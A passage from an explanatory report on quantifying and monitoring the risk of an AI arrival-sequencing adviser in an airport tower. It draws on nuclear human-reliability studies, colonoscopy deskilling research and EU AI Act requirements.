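Multiplying the three upper limits would give a result 90 times the median, which is too pessimistic because the three inputs are unlikely to all be that high at once. The mean is about one in 2.4 million, four times the median, because a few very high values raise it. An analyst who reports the product of the medians as the expected risk would therefore understate it.

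If the limit is one possible collision per million arrivals, the median and the mean meet it but the 95th percentile does not. The chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is about 9%. The regulator should say beforehand which of these figures has to pass.

### Inputs that could reverse the decision

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. In this example, knowing the miss rate exactly would lower the 95th percentile only to about 1.3 per million, which is still over the limit. Reducing the error factor for the go-around from 10 to 3 would lower it to about 0.7 per million. The airport should therefore spend its money on studying go-arounds.

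The answer changes if the criterion is that ISA must be no riskier than today's operation. In the earlier comparison, controllers without ISA made a wrong sequence once in 100 arrivals, and nobody corrected 2.5% of these in time. The go-around probability cancels out if ISA does not affect it, and ISA loses its advantage when

0.001 × miss rate = 0.01 × 0.025

The decision reverses at a miss rate of 0.25. The medical trials suggested a range of 0.1 to 0.8, so the actual rate could fall on either side of that threshold, and a trial with planted errors to measure the rate would be worth its cost.

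A simulation that compares the two operations must use the same drawn go-around probability for both. With the ranges above, and treating today's other error rates as known, the chance that ISA makes the tower less safe is about 17%. Drawing the go-around probability separately for each operation would raise this to 34% without any change in the tower.

Varying one input at a time can also miss a combination that reverses the result. ISA is still safer than today's operation if the miss rate is 0.18, or if go-arounds fail 1.5 times as often with ISA as without it. If both are true, ISA is about 8% riskier.

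### How well analysts predicted real crews

These calculations depend on human error probabilities. Two nuclear studies compared such probabilities with the performance of real crews. In *The International HRA Empirical Study*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 14 licensed crews handled emergencies in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at up to 15 defined tasks. The analysts did not see the crews' results, and the staff who scored the crews did not see the predictions.

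The emergencies came in basic and harder versions. When a steam generator tube ruptured, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. When the radiation indicators that help reveal the rupture also failed, seven of the 14 did not do so in time. When feedwater was lost and two of three water-level readings were wrong, seven of the ten crews analysed started emergency cooling too late.

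Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the remaining predictions differed by a factor of about ten in the feedwater scenarios and up to 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios. No method was consistently cautious, and the same method could give one of the highest probabilities for one task and one of the lowest for another. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a method with a reputation for caution gives an upper limit.

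Many predicted failure probabilities were too low for the hardest tasks. One team predicted a 2.5% chance of failure for a task that every crew failed. The team had assumed diagnosis was complete once the crew began following emergency procedures, but crews still had to interpret what they saw. This is a concern for AI advice because several of the hardest tasks involved missing or misleading information.

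The analysts tended to be too pessimistic about recovery after a first failure. All seven crews that started emergency cooling too late to meet the first deadline still started it before core damage. Most analyst teams had used dependence rules from THERP and expected more failures. Seven successes rule out a failure rate above about 35% at 95% confidence, which is inconsistent with high dependence but not with low or moderate dependence. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests weighing the effect of the first failure against new information the crew receives. At Alicante, a reviewer could ask what the controller would see or hear after first accepting a wrong sequence.

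The study provides much less information about easy tasks. With no failures among 14 crews, the 90% interval for the failure probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so two predictions that differ 1,000-fold could both be consistent with the data.

### Two teams using the same method

Teams in the international study had mostly used different methods, so the study could not easily separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore had nine teams use four methods, with at least two teams per method. The teams visited a US nuclear plant, interviewed its trainers, and then predicted the performance of four crews in the plant's training simulator.

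All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. The predicted failure probabilities generally followed this order, but most methods underestimated the probability of failing the hardest task. Estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of ten or less. The two SPAR-H teams agreed less well, and one of them gave similar probabilities for easy and hard tasks.

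Some of the agreement may have been luck. After interviews about the hardest task, one of two teams using the same method thought the crews' experience would help them, while the other thought their training was inadequate. The teams agreed on the crews' stress and the type of action required, but one consistently gave probabilities for errors in carrying out the action that were about ten times as high as the other's. It had used a different calculation that the method allowed and had divided the tasks into more steps.

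When two analysts reach the same number, the reviewer should also compare their reasons. If one blames the display and the other blames training, they would recommend different improvements, and at least one of them might not reduce the error rate.

### A missing benchmark for human-AI teams

No published study appears to have run a comparable blind test of predictions about human-AI teams. The medical trials of 2025 and 2026 provide counts of missed AI errors, but a benchmark also needs analysts to make predictions before seeing those counts. The language-model simulation of nuclear crews was not blind, because its developers already knew how the two historical accidents had ended.

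Boring, Forester and colleagues draw lessons from the international study that would apply to such a benchmark. They stress comparing the predicted reasons for failure as well as the numbers, and considering what helps crews as well as what hinders them. To test an AI adviser, researchers running the benchmark would also have to keep the software version constant and include silent failures. They should plant some errors that people find hard to catch, since these provide more information in a small trial. If seven of 14 people miss an error, the 90% interval for the probability of missing it is about 0.3 to 0.7, which would contradict a prediction of 0.03.

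Until someone runs such a test, a reviewer should expect a range of at least tenfold, for example 0.03 to 0.3, for any miss rate that comes only from HRA. Analysts differed by about that much when they applied established methods to the nuclear tasks those methods were designed for.

### Signs of a weak assessment

The reviewer can check for several common faults without repeating the whole analysis.

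| Sign | Why it matters | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying human and AI error rates as if they were independent | The same cases may be hard for both, and advice can mislead people | Recalculate with high dependence |
| Human error rates from unaided work | They leave out the effect of wrong advice | Trace each rate to its source and see what the participants were shown |
| Test data unlike the operation | Errors may cluster in conditions missing from the test | Compare the test conditions with a year of operating records |
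| No scenario for silent AI failure | Staff may treat silence as reassurance | Look for an event that starts with a missing alert and has its own miss rate |
| Single figures without ranges | The result may pass only at the best estimate | Ask for the mean, the 95th percentile and the inputs that affect them most |

A fault in an assessment matters if correcting it could change the decision. If the reviewer replaced a miss rate of 0.1 with THERP's high-dependence value of 0.55, ISA would still meet a limit of one possible collision per million arrivals. But it would be 2.2 times as risky as today's operation, so under a relative criterion the reviewer should reject the assessment or ask for a trial.

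### What can invalidate an accepted number

A model update can make the team less safe even if it makes the AI more accurate. Suppose a new version of ISA cuts the rate of wrong sequences from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but the remaining errors look more plausible and controllers miss 30% of them instead of 10%. Uncaught errors then rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 arrivals. A test on recorded traffic would not reveal this, so controllers would have to try to catch a sample of the new errors.

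A new interface can change the miss rate even if the model stays the same. A sound alert may help controllers notice changes, or they may start looking at the display only when it sounds. Staffing changes can also affect the miss rate. If the assessment assumed that a second controller catches half of the errors the first one misses, removing that position would double the miss rate.

Growing reliance could gradually push the miss rate past 0.25, the point at which ISA loses its advantage. Because reliance grows without a definite start date, there is no date to prompt a review.

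Lost skill matters most when the AI is off or has failed. Suppose controllers use ISA for 80% of arrivals and sequence the rest by hand. With the earlier figures, the tower as a whole would remain safer than before ISA unless manual sequencing errors became about 3.4 times as frequent. This assumes that controllers correct the same share of those errors as before, but they may correct a smaller share if they have lost skill.

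### Unaided detection after routine AI use

Medicine provides the most direct measurements of whether professionals lose skill after using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

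Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. With AI on, the rate was 25.3%, also below the original rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

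The study does not establish that AI caused the fall, because it was observational and the two periods differed in other ways. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The detection rate for advanced adenomas also hardly changed, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods.

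In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task when AI took over some of the searching. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

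*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors (odds ratio 1.03).

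Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors includes a reduction of up to 24% in the odds of detection, so a smaller lasting loss is still possible. A tower that switches ISA on and off is more like the Polish centres, but neither study measured how well people catch an AI's errors.

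### When monitoring should trigger reassessment

A new model version, interface or staffing plan should trigger a review before it is introduced. Gradual changes require measurements with agreed thresholds. The baselines below are invented for a tower with 100,000 arrivals a year.

| Measure | Expected count | Reassess at |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per month, out of 2,000 sequence changes | 60 | Fewer than 37 or more than 83 |
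| Planted errors missed, out of 40 in simulator training | 4 | 8 or more |
| Near misses per year: go-arounds after an uncaught ISA error | 10 | 17 or more |
| Uncaught ISA errors per year without a timely go-around | 0.01 | 1 |
| Errors without ISA, out of 400 sequences in the simulator | 4 | 9 or more |

Controllers will miss eight or more of 40 planted errors in about 4% of test rounds if their true miss rate is still 0.1, and in about 82% if it has risen to 0.25. The threshold of 17 go-arounds gives a false alarm in about 3% of years and detects a doubling of the go-around rate in about 78%. These figures assume that errors are independent, so a tower where a few controllers make most of the errors would need more data. Testing should continue even after a good round, because planted errors are easier to catch than rare real ones.

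The override rate has both an upper and a lower threshold because a change in either direction can be a bad sign. Overrides may rise because ISA has become less accurate or because controllers have stopped trusting it. If they fall, ISA may have improved, or controllers may have stopped checking it. An analyst can find out which by comparing a sample of accepted and rejected sequences with the actual landing times.

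Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling practice with the AI off. The last row of the table applies this advice to the tower. An airport that monitored only the combined result might not notice a loss of manual skill until ISA failed.

When a threshold is crossed, the operator should stop relying on the accepted figure, find the cause and re-estimate the affected input, even though the operation may still be safe. The plan should also specify whether staff may keep using the AI in the meantime. After an uncaught error with no timely go-around, switching ISA off is a reasonable default if controllers have kept up their manual skills.

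### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require risk management and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

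Article 9 will require providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify, estimate and evaluate known and reasonably foreseeable risks, taking account of foreseeable misuse and data from monitoring after release. They must then reduce the risks until the remaining ones are acceptable. Article 14 will require a design that people can oversee effectively. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

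The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It does not require a calculated accident frequency, set a general numerical limit or prescribe a method such as PRA. A provider might set a threshold for the AI's accuracy without estimating how often people miss its errors. European standards may add detail. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

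For civil aviation, the Act largely just requires EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules, so a tool such as ISA would mainly have to satisfy the aviation rules.

Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after release. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they no longer have to use a European Commission template, so they can build the plan around measures such as planted-error detection.

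The legal test for an update differs from the one a risk assessor needs. A high-risk system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the legal duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that such a change triggers the full set of duties, including a conformity assessment. Retraining a model on new data might not count as a significant design change, but it could still invalidate the accident estimate if people find the new model's errors harder to catch.
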